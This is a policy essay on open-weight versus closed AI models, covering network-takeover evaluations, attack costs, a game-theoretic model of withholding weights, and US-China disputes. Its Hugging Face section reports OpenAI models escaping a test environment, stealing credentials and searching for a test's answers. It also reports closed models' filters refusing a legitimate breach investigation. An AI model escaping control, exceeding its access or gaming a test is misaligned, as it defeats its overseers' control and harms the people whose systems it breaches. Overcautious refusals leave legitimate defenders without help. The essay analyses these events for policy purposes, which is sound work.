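AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled on the network lacked a hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. But the network was in some ways easier to attack than most real ones. It had no staff defending it, and setting off alarms did not count against the models.

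### What does an attack cost?

A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would help little if they all stalled at the same point.

A fairer comparison uses only the short tasks that both models solved every time. On these, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about 45 times less. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The savings are largest on simple work that the cheap model can do reliably. That helps a criminal trying the same basic attack on thousands of small businesses as much as a volunteer checking thousands of programs for common mistakes.

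AISI based these figures on the prices that developers advertise for their own services. Someone who wants to avoid being watched would have to rent or buy processors instead, and might pay a lot more.

### Did an open model catch up on schedule?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model announced on April 7, 2026, was the first model to take over the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. If open models were four to seven months behind, an open model that could match it was due between early August and early November.

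Kimi K3 was the first open model to take over the network, slightly earlier than expected. Moonshot AI launched it on July 16 and published the weights later that month. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together, and it succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Released or announced | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete takeovers in ten attempts |
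|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Best American models tested by July | Closed | 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Kimi K3 succeeded once, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Mythos Preview's could be from about 7% to 65%, so the two rates might even be the same. The average number of steps is more informative because it uses all ten attempts. By that measure, Kimi K3 was close to Opus 4.6, which was five months older, and clearly behind Mythos Preview.

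Kimi K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious attacks run the attacker's own code on the victim's machine. The best closed models managed this for about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models but solved none of the problems in Irregular's harder research set.

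Z.ai announced a better candidate, GLM-5.3, on August 14 and published the weights about two weeks later, less than five months after Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, it came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

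These are Z.ai's own results, and the company had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones. AISI's blog had listed no test of the model by late October. An open model matching Mythos Preview probably arrived on schedule, but nobody seems to have shown this on the network that Mythos Preview was the first to beat.

According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but further training more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting flaws. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for hacking in 2025, it hardly improved. Further training may therefore improve a published model's hacking ability much more now than it did then, though few attackers have Z.ai's staff, data and computing power.

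If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking in September 2026, an open equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. This is a rough guess. AISI warned that its measurements don't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in April.

The lag also overstates how much more useful a closed model is to a criminal. AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. A criminal might get further with Kimi K3, which complies with harmful requests, than with a stronger model that refuses them.

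There is less evidence about real attacks. According to Axios, researchers at the company Dream found that open-source AI agents were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This doesn't establish that the attackers used open weights, because an agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, and open-source agents can also run on closed models.

### What did open weights do for Hugging Face?

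The clearest case of an open model helping a defender comes from the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Between July 9 and 13, 2026, an AI agent broke into the company's systems, took passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of computers. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate an attack with leading closed models. This required giving the models large amounts of the attacker's code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that running the model locally kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving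 its systems. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models that had refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's closed models, which had escaped from a test environment and were searching Hugging Face's data for the answers to a hacking test. An open model helped the victim, so the incident was the opposite of what critics of open weights usually fear.

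But the incident also shows an advantage of keeping weights private. Hugging Face could not initially tell which model had attacked it. OpenAI's employees found signs of the escape in their own systems, and the company later deactivated the prototype that had taken part. If criminals had used a downloaded model, its developer would have had no record of the model's activity and could not have switched it off.

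The case shows that safety filters can block legitimate work in an emergency and that an open model can do the work instead. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether open weights prevent more harm than they cause. Hugging Face also had the hardware and expertise to run a very large model at short notice, which a hospital or town council probably lacks.

Closed developers could offer another remedy by letting verified investigators past their filters. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, argued that the lack of such access was more of a problem than the filters themselves. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, she recommends a self-hosted model as a backup, not as a substitute for providers' safeguards. Hugging Face also said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Still, verified access would not solve the privacy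 problem, since a victim might not want to send stolen passwords to another company.

GLM-5.2 is Chinese, so its success isn't direct evidence that American companies need to publish weights. It would be direct evidence in the case of a defender that cannot use Chinese models, such as an American military contractor, if the available American models were too weak for the job.

### Who benefits more from a model that finds flaws?

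Finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the core of the Linux operating system. It has offered free scans to maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers. If they fix a flaw before criminals find it, everyone who installs the update is safe from it.

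Attackers have an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, early polling of experts suggests that AI may help attackers more, at least in the short term. Defenders also have less use for an unreliable model. If an attacker's AI makes a mistake, the attacker can usually try again, but a mistake in a hospital's security system could shut down the hospital.

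Open models may therefore help large software projects and hurt small organizations. The projects have people who can check the AI's findings and write fixes. The small organizations are often slow to install those fixes, and their networks resemble the weakly defended one that Kimi K3 took over. This is only a plausible guess, because nobody seems to have measured the difference.

When a closed model shows a new hacking skill, the lag gives defenders perhaps four to seven months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same skill, provided they know about the skill and can use the closed model themselves. Z.ai gave selected security companies a head start of only two weeks with GLM-5.3, which may be long enough to find important flaws but is rarely long enough for everyone to install the fixes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require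 organizations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. The two companies can keep that requirement for as long as they like.

### Why is biology different?

A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of computers overnight. A new vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, and then health workers have to give it to people one at a time. A good AI model shortens only some of these steps, and a virus can spread by itself in the meantime. Even if AI helped attackers and defenders equally with design, the attackers could finish long before the defenders.

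Biological attacks are also much harder to carry out than most cyberattacks. A hacker can work entirely on a computer, but someone who wants a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a model can't simply provide. Far fewer people want to start a pandemic than want to steal money. Governments can make biological attacks harder still, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. These obstacles make an attack unlikely in any given year, but a successful one could kill millions.

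Wallace and colleagues' study is still the best public test of an American open model's biological risk. It found a small added risk, but it dates from August 2025. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help states with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction.

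Open models have since caught up with Opus 4.6 at hacking, but this doesn't show that they have caught up in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. This measures how willing the model is to answer, not whether its answers would help anyone make a weapon. It also matters less than it seems to, since users can remove the safeguards anyway. A danger that developers can't rule out may not exist, but if they release the weights and it does, they can't undo the release.

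Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data seems more promising than refusals, since users can't reactivate what a model never learned. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defenses available and cite recent studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models made safe only after training. They also point out its main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

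Two other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's attempt at filtering with gpt-oss made no noticeable difference, perhaps because it removed only about half of the material it targeted. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering removed the targeted abilities from open models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language, and did little other damage, but that fine-tuning might bring those abilities back.

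AISI also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialized biological tools from published papers. If the agents can do this well, keeping a tool's files private will give little protection once its designers have described how it works. Developers would then have to be careful about what they publish in papers as well as which weights they release.

### Does it matter if each release adds only a little?

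People often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is small, and the argument fits recent American releases well. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, anyone could already download the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, less than half as many as Meta's model, so it should run on the same desktop computers. Nobody seems to have published comparable hacking tests of Muse Spark Open, but since it trails both Chinese models on Terminal-Bench, it probably gives hackers little they didn't already have.

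How much an open release helps attackers depends partly on which substitutes count. Four publicly released closed models had already taken over AISI's network when Kimi K3 did it. Kimi K3 arguably added nothing new if those models count, but if only models that no company can monitor count, it gave attackers their first tool able to take over such a network alone. Excluding closed models seems fairer for ordinary criminals, whom a closed provider can refuse or report. Including them is more reasonable for a hostile intelligence service, which has skilled hackers and may be able to use closed models through false accounts. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, similarly expects opportunistic attackers to gain the most from a release because they have the fewest substitutes.

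Small additions can also add up quickly. In June, GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps and never took over the network. A month later, Kimi K3 averaged 17 and took it over once. Kimi K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, up from GLM-5.2's 24%. A reviewer who compared Kimi K3 only with GLM-5.2 might have judged the improvement moderate and approved the release, and Kimi K3 would then have become the next developer's baseline.

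Even a small increase in the risk of a catastrophe can be too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release raises the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from 1% to 1.1%, and that the pandemic would kill 10 million people. Most tests could not detect that increase, but it would cause 10,000 additional expected deaths a year, and ten such releases would double the original risk.

Developers can keep the baseline from rising by comparing each model with what people could do without general-purpose AI, as Meta's safety rules do. Tse and colleagues instead suggest that developers periodically review whether the total increase calls for a stricter limit. They also want open models to face lower danger thresholds than closed ones.

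Judging releases against a fixed baseline, rather than against models already public, also has a drawback. If an equally dangerous model is already public, a company that withholds its own prevents little harm and deprives defenders, researchers and businesses of a tool. The marginal-risk argument is therefore a reasonable way to judge a single company's release when a true equivalent is available, but a poor way to judge whether developers as a group are publishing too much. It also can't justify publishing a model that is the first to give attackers a dangerous ability, and the companies most likely to have such a model are the American ones with the strongest closed systems.

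## Who would be held back if American developers stopped publishing weights?

If American developers stopped publishing weights now, China would lose very little, because Chinese companies already publish better models. This would mostly hurt people who need a model they can run themselves but can't or won't use a Chinese one, such as American military contractors. Withholding the weights of a model as strong as the best closed ones would matter more, since for some months nobody could download an equivalent.

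### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey offers a way to calculate who would be held back. He starts from the fact that withholding a model rarely keeps its abilities from anyone forever. People look for substitutes, and some find them sooner than others. If hostile states find them sooner than volunteer programmers and small hospitals do, withholding the model delays defenders more than attackers.

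He divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence services and rich criminal gangs, can steal a model, distill one, buy access through intermediaries or train their own. Defenders are the many separate organizations and programmers who protect software and networks. Opportunistic attackers have little money or skill and mostly use whatever is easy to get.

The first two groups find substitutes at a rate λ (lambda), so their average wait is 1/λ years. Commey then counts early access as worth more than late access, using a discount rate ρ (rho) of 0.35 a year. Someone who has the model from today onward gets 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years of access. Someone who must first find a substitute gets, on average:

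A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

He also asks what a release would add by a particular date. It adds nothing for people who would have found a substitute by then anyway. The chance that someone is still without one after t years is e^(−λt), so if the model's ability counts as one unit, that is also the average amount the release adds. With Commey's illustrative rates, the results are:

| | Adversaries | Defenders |
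|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute, λ | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | About 13 months | About 17 months |
| Discounted years of access if the developer withholds the model | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| Discounted years of access if the developer publishes it | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Ability that release adds after one year | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Withholding costs the defenders more, but not by much, and the result is easy to overturn. The last row assumes that the model is equally useful to both sides. Elsewhere Commey sets its direct usefulness at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which would narrow the gap to 0.43 against 0.47. (He counts the benefit of having many defenders at work separately.)

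The ranking reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5. Release then adds 0.82 of a unit to the adversaries after one year and 0.22 to the defenders. A closed developer could create similar conditions by quickly giving verified defenders access while keeping attackers out.

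Opportunistic attackers are the strongest reason to withhold weights. They have almost no way to get a substitute, so nearly all the capability a release gives them is capability they would otherwise lack. Commey assumes that built-in safeguards would prevent 62% of the harm these attackers do, even though skilled users can remove the safeguards. That figure looks high, because the House Homeland Security Committee report says that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model. Once one person has posted the modified model, others can download it for free.

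### Which policy wins?

Commey compares four policies: keeping the model closed, giving selected defenders early access before publishing, publishing immediately with safeguards, and publishing with hardly any. He scores each by its benefits minus the harm from attacks, and subtracts a further penalty from the open policies because nobody can recall published weights.

With his baseline values, the head start narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards. He then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as the amount of opportunistic misuse and the speed at which defenders put a model to work. The table shows how often each policy came first when he drew the inputs from his main ranges and from wider ones:

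| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model closed | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Head start for defenders, then publish | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Publish with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The 18.3% in the first column is the share of combinations in which closed models are best, not the probability that they are best. Commey spread the combinations evenly over ranges that he chose himself, and no data show that real conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere in them. The share also depends on the ranges, and with a narrower set than either of these, keeping the model closed wins in only 7.7% of combinations.

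The calculation is more useful for showing which facts matter. Keeping the model closed comes out ahead in 2.5% of the combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. How quickly adversaries find substitutes, which both sides argue about constantly, makes less difference. That share falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest.

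Commey also shows why a head start can help defenders very little. It helps only if they deploy protection before the developer publishes and before adversaries find a substitute. At Commey's baseline rates, the average defender needs almost five months to do this. The chance of finishing within the two weeks that Z.ai allowed for GLM-5.3 is about 9%. With a one-year head start, the chance would be about 70%.

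### How long would the wait really be?

Commey lists six quantities that his calculation depends on and that nobody has measured. They include how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to find one they can legally use, and how many attackers could act only if the weights were public.

A hostile state would wait roughly zero time for an equivalent to the models that American companies actually publish, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are already public. Commey treats this as a special case. If a hostile state already has an equivalent, withholding a model does not reduce that state's abilities and is justified only if it prevents enough misuse by others to outweigh what defenders lose.

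Many of those others have the Chinese models too. According to the House chairmen, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. American developers could not have prevented such an attack by keeping their weights private.

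An American company might also publish a model as good as the best closed ones. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. If five months is the average wait for a comparable Chinese open model, λ is 2.4. For anyone able to use the Chinese substitute, the American release would then add 0.55 of a unit after three months but only 0.09 after a year. It would therefore make little difference in a long competition but could make a large one in a war or crisis that began soon after the release. This estimate applies only to hacking, and the wait may be longer for other abilities.

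Commey's assumption that each group searches for a substitute independently fits the Chinese releases badly, because everyone got the same substitute at once when Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on July 27. Since then, the important differences between groups have been whether they have the hardware and staff to run a Chinese model and whether they are allowed to use it. A foreign intelligence service has the resources and the permission, but a small American hospital may lack a suitable computer, and an American defense contractor may not be allowed to use the model.

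### Is Beijing closing the supply?

All this depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish weights. China's government has prepared to limit open releases but had not stopped them by late October.

On July 8, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). But according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, leaders of Chinese laboratories said at a conference in Shanghai later that month that the government had not pressed them to close their models.

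On October 16, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The draft would also cover AI agents that serve national defense, core government work or critical information systems. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so the rules target transfers of the technology itself. In its October commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS called the draft a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights.

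The details are milder than that suggests. AsiaOne reported in October that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration now required to release models openly and license them abroad. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, but isn't doing so.

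Beijing has good reasons to let most releases continue. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that open weights help China compensate for its shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a common model to design for. They expect Beijing to sort models into three tiers. Companies would release basic models freely and submit frontier models for a security review, while the most sensitive models would stay inside China. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, also thinks the most powerful Chinese models are unlikely to remain free to download.

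Chinese companies may close their models even without being ordered to. Each generation is more expensive to train, and a company that gives its model away has to recover the cost somehow. By April 2026 some Chinese laboratories had begun keeping their latest weights private, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, which cites the newsletter ChinaTalk.

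If China stopped publishing weights entirely, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would stay in circulation but gradually fall behind. The Chinese army could presumably still use the models kept in China, while Russia, Iran, criminals and small defenders everywhere would lose that supply of new models. American releases would then give China no more than they do now, but would give everyone else considerably more. American developers would also have to drop the argument that attackers already have something better, because it depends on China continuing to publish.

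### The July dispute over Kimi K3

The US government could also ban Chinese models, which would end the supply for law-abiding Americans at least. Officials seriously discussed a ban in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

Within a day of its launch on July 16, the model became the first from China to top a popular ranking for building the visible part of websites, displacing Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). It came third on several broader measures, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AKE's *China* (2026). It was also much cheaper than American models of similar quality.

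Some officials had wanted to act against Chinese models for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that they considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organizations, which would effectively cut off American access without a license.
- The National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director could issue a warning about Chinese laboratories.
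- The president could order American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains to restrict the models.

Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. By July 2026, Sriram Krishnan, one of the main opponents of restrictions, had left the White House, and Kimi K3 had given supporters a new argument.

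That week the administration accused Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation but still praised open weights, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but said large, covert operations against American companies were unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for such operations. The administration therefore objected more to how Moonshot had allegedly trained the model and where the model came from than to its publication. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* likewise found nobody in Washington pushing to ban open-weight models in general.

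David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, blamed American competitors, writing that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". He did not name the companies in that sentence, but he described them as a duopoly, and Axios discussed OpenAI and Anthropic. An unnamed source told Axios that the leading closed laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months.

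### Who signed the letter, and why?

The technology companies' letter of July 24 responded to this talk of restrictions. The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signers, and the version Microsoft later posted has about 270. The letter never mentions China. It asks the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models, help startups and researchers get computing power, and pay for shared data and testing tools. It also asks officials to pursue unlawful extraction from closed models without restricting distillation in general.

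Most of the signers would gain from open-weight releases. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent those chips out. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that want cheap models. DoorDash was already using cheap Chinese models. The signatures therefore add little support to the argument, though these interests don't make it wrong.

OpenAI and Google are the more surprising signers, since they sell access to closed models. They were not on the original list, and Anthropic did not sign. A ban on cheap competitors would help OpenAI and Google, so their signatures are some evidence against Sacks's accusation. But the letter didn't commit them to publishing anything, and refusing to sign would have drawn attention. Reflection AI also signed against its immediate interest, since a ban would remove its strongest competitors.

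The letter's security argument is weak where it compares open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect for mistakes. Programmers can correct a faulty line of source code, but they can't correct a model's weights in the same way. Publishing weights therefore helps outsiders study a model much more than repair it.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded a few days later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever advocated banning open weights and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good.

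His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether Chinese companies publish their models. The most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security services. Barring American businesses from using Kimi K3 would do nothing about such a model.

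His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. Here he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones. But banning American businesses from using open weights would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

Amodei proposes three measures instead:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He argues that China can't build stronger models than America's without American chips.
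2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not past them.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

He also rejects the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where defenses take much longer to prepare than attacks. He wants tests to settle such questions case by case.

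Amodei's reasoning about the business ban is persuasive, and his opposition to it is more credible because Anthropic would profit if its customers could not switch to Kimi K3. The three measures suit Anthropic better. Chip controls cost it little but hurt Nvidia's sales, and action against distillation protects the product that Moonshot allegedly copied. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but they could be much harder for open developers to pass, because an open model would have to stay safe after fine-tuning. If no very capable model can meet that standard, a testing law would in effect ban publishing the strongest weights.

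The tests would also need to be international. If only American developers had to take them, attackers could use an untested Chinese model. Amodei acknowledges this and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring the tests for any model sold or offered in the American market. That would give Chinese companies a reason to take part, but a criminal could still download a model that had failed.

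The industry largely won the dispute. The administration had considered sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, but after the outcry it focused on making American models more competitive, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

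In Commey's terms, a ban on Chinese models would have lengthened the wait only for people who obey American law. Hugging Face, for example, would have had to investigate July's break-in without GLM-5.2. If American developers had also stopped publishing, legitimate American users would have had no new open models, while foreign armies and criminals would have had nearly as many as before.

### How many people use Chinese weights?

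The AI Action Plan supports American open models partly because they could spread American influence abroad, and the same reasoning leads some officials to fear that Chinese models could spread Chinese influence in the United States. Judging either claim requires knowing how widely people use the models.

Most public data on the use of open models comes from Hugging Face. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that by March 2026 other developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, making it the largest family on the site. Longform.social reports, citing the same paper, that Chinese laboratories made seven of the ten most downloaded models there in November and December 2025. In *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI companies, cites an ATOM report that Qwen's share of new fine-tuned models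 rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

These numbers show that developers like Chinese models, but they measure dependence poorly. An automated system may download the same file thousands of times, while a company that serves millions of customers may download it once. Many fine-tuned models are experiments that nobody uses. Small models also get more downloads than large ones because more people can run them.

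The House chairmen's report of November 20 has better evidence because two committees questioned companies directly, starting in April. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees also examined whether American businesses had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The article also reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, which it had built into a larger system, would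 take six months, but said it could switch away from most of what it used.

Both companies use Chinese models heavily and routinely, but neither had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. China's developers also receive no customer data from this use, and the committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending such data to China. Two companies can't represent the whole economy, and the committees chose these two because they were known to use Chinese models.

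### What power does a publisher keep?

The chairmen compare Chinese AI to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen think models could be a worse problem, because users can rename them, modify them and build them into other products until nobody knows where they came from.

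The comparison with telephone networks is good on the cost of removing the technology but much weaker on the supplier's control over it. A telephone network needs spare parts, software updates and often the manufacturer's engineers, so the manufacturer can disrupt it by withdrawing them. Airbnb can run its copies of Qwen without anything further from Alibaba, which has no ordinary way to switch them off.

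A publisher does keep some power over the next version. A company that has built its products around Qwen will want the improved Qwen, and the developer can charge for it, delay it or refuse to publish it. The chairmen report that some new Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". But this power lasts only while users lack a good alternative. DoorDash's six months is probably a fair guide to how long switching takes in a difficult case. That delay is a nuisance for a delivery company, but it doesn't give the publisher power over the company's country.

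The publisher also chooses what the model learns. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the Communist Party's controls on information are embedded in Chinese models and spread with them. Users can fine-tune a model to answer differently, but most won't check its account of Chinese politics if they only want it to summarize support calls. This influence is real but hard to direct, because the developer can't adjust it after publication. A deliberately hidden flaw would be far more useful to a hostile state. The chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, which is a better reason to keep those models out of power stations than the risk of depending on them.

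The products sold alongside open weights may bring more influence than the weights themselves. An essay in Lawfare argues that China is repeating its telecommunications strategy in poorer countries by offering the model almost free to create demand for the connected technology needed to run it. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, also sees open models as Beijing's chance to bring other countries onto Chinese technology. If a ministry buys Chinese chips and data centers to run the free model, China gains much the same power that Huawei's networks gave it. The American plan to export chips and models together relies on the same mechanism. In both cases most of the power comes from the hardware, and the hardware supplier has that power even over a customer who runs someone else's model.

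Closed models give their developers, and their developers' governments, much more power than open ones do. The United States demonstrated this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foreign customers lost access immediately and learned that it could happen again. Another Lawfare essay describes a lasting loss of trust. A Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls, and even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers to use open weights to "control their fate". According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan said at a CNAS event that he expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models at the margin.

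The influence argument therefore partly undermines itself. Foreign governments like open weights because the publisher can't take them away, but that also means the publisher gains little power when they adopt them. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, suggests that a country can spread its technology so widely that the rest of the world "gets hooked". Publication can benefit a country by making its tools familiar and its companies well known, but even users who depend on the weights don't need to obey the publisher, because they have their own copy.

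The benefit to the United States of publishing weights may be largely that it denies influence to China. But Chinese companies already lead in open models, so few foreign users would have to switch if American developers stopped publishing today. The United States would lose more if Beijing restricted China's best models, because American developers would then be giving up open models just as their strongest competitors did.
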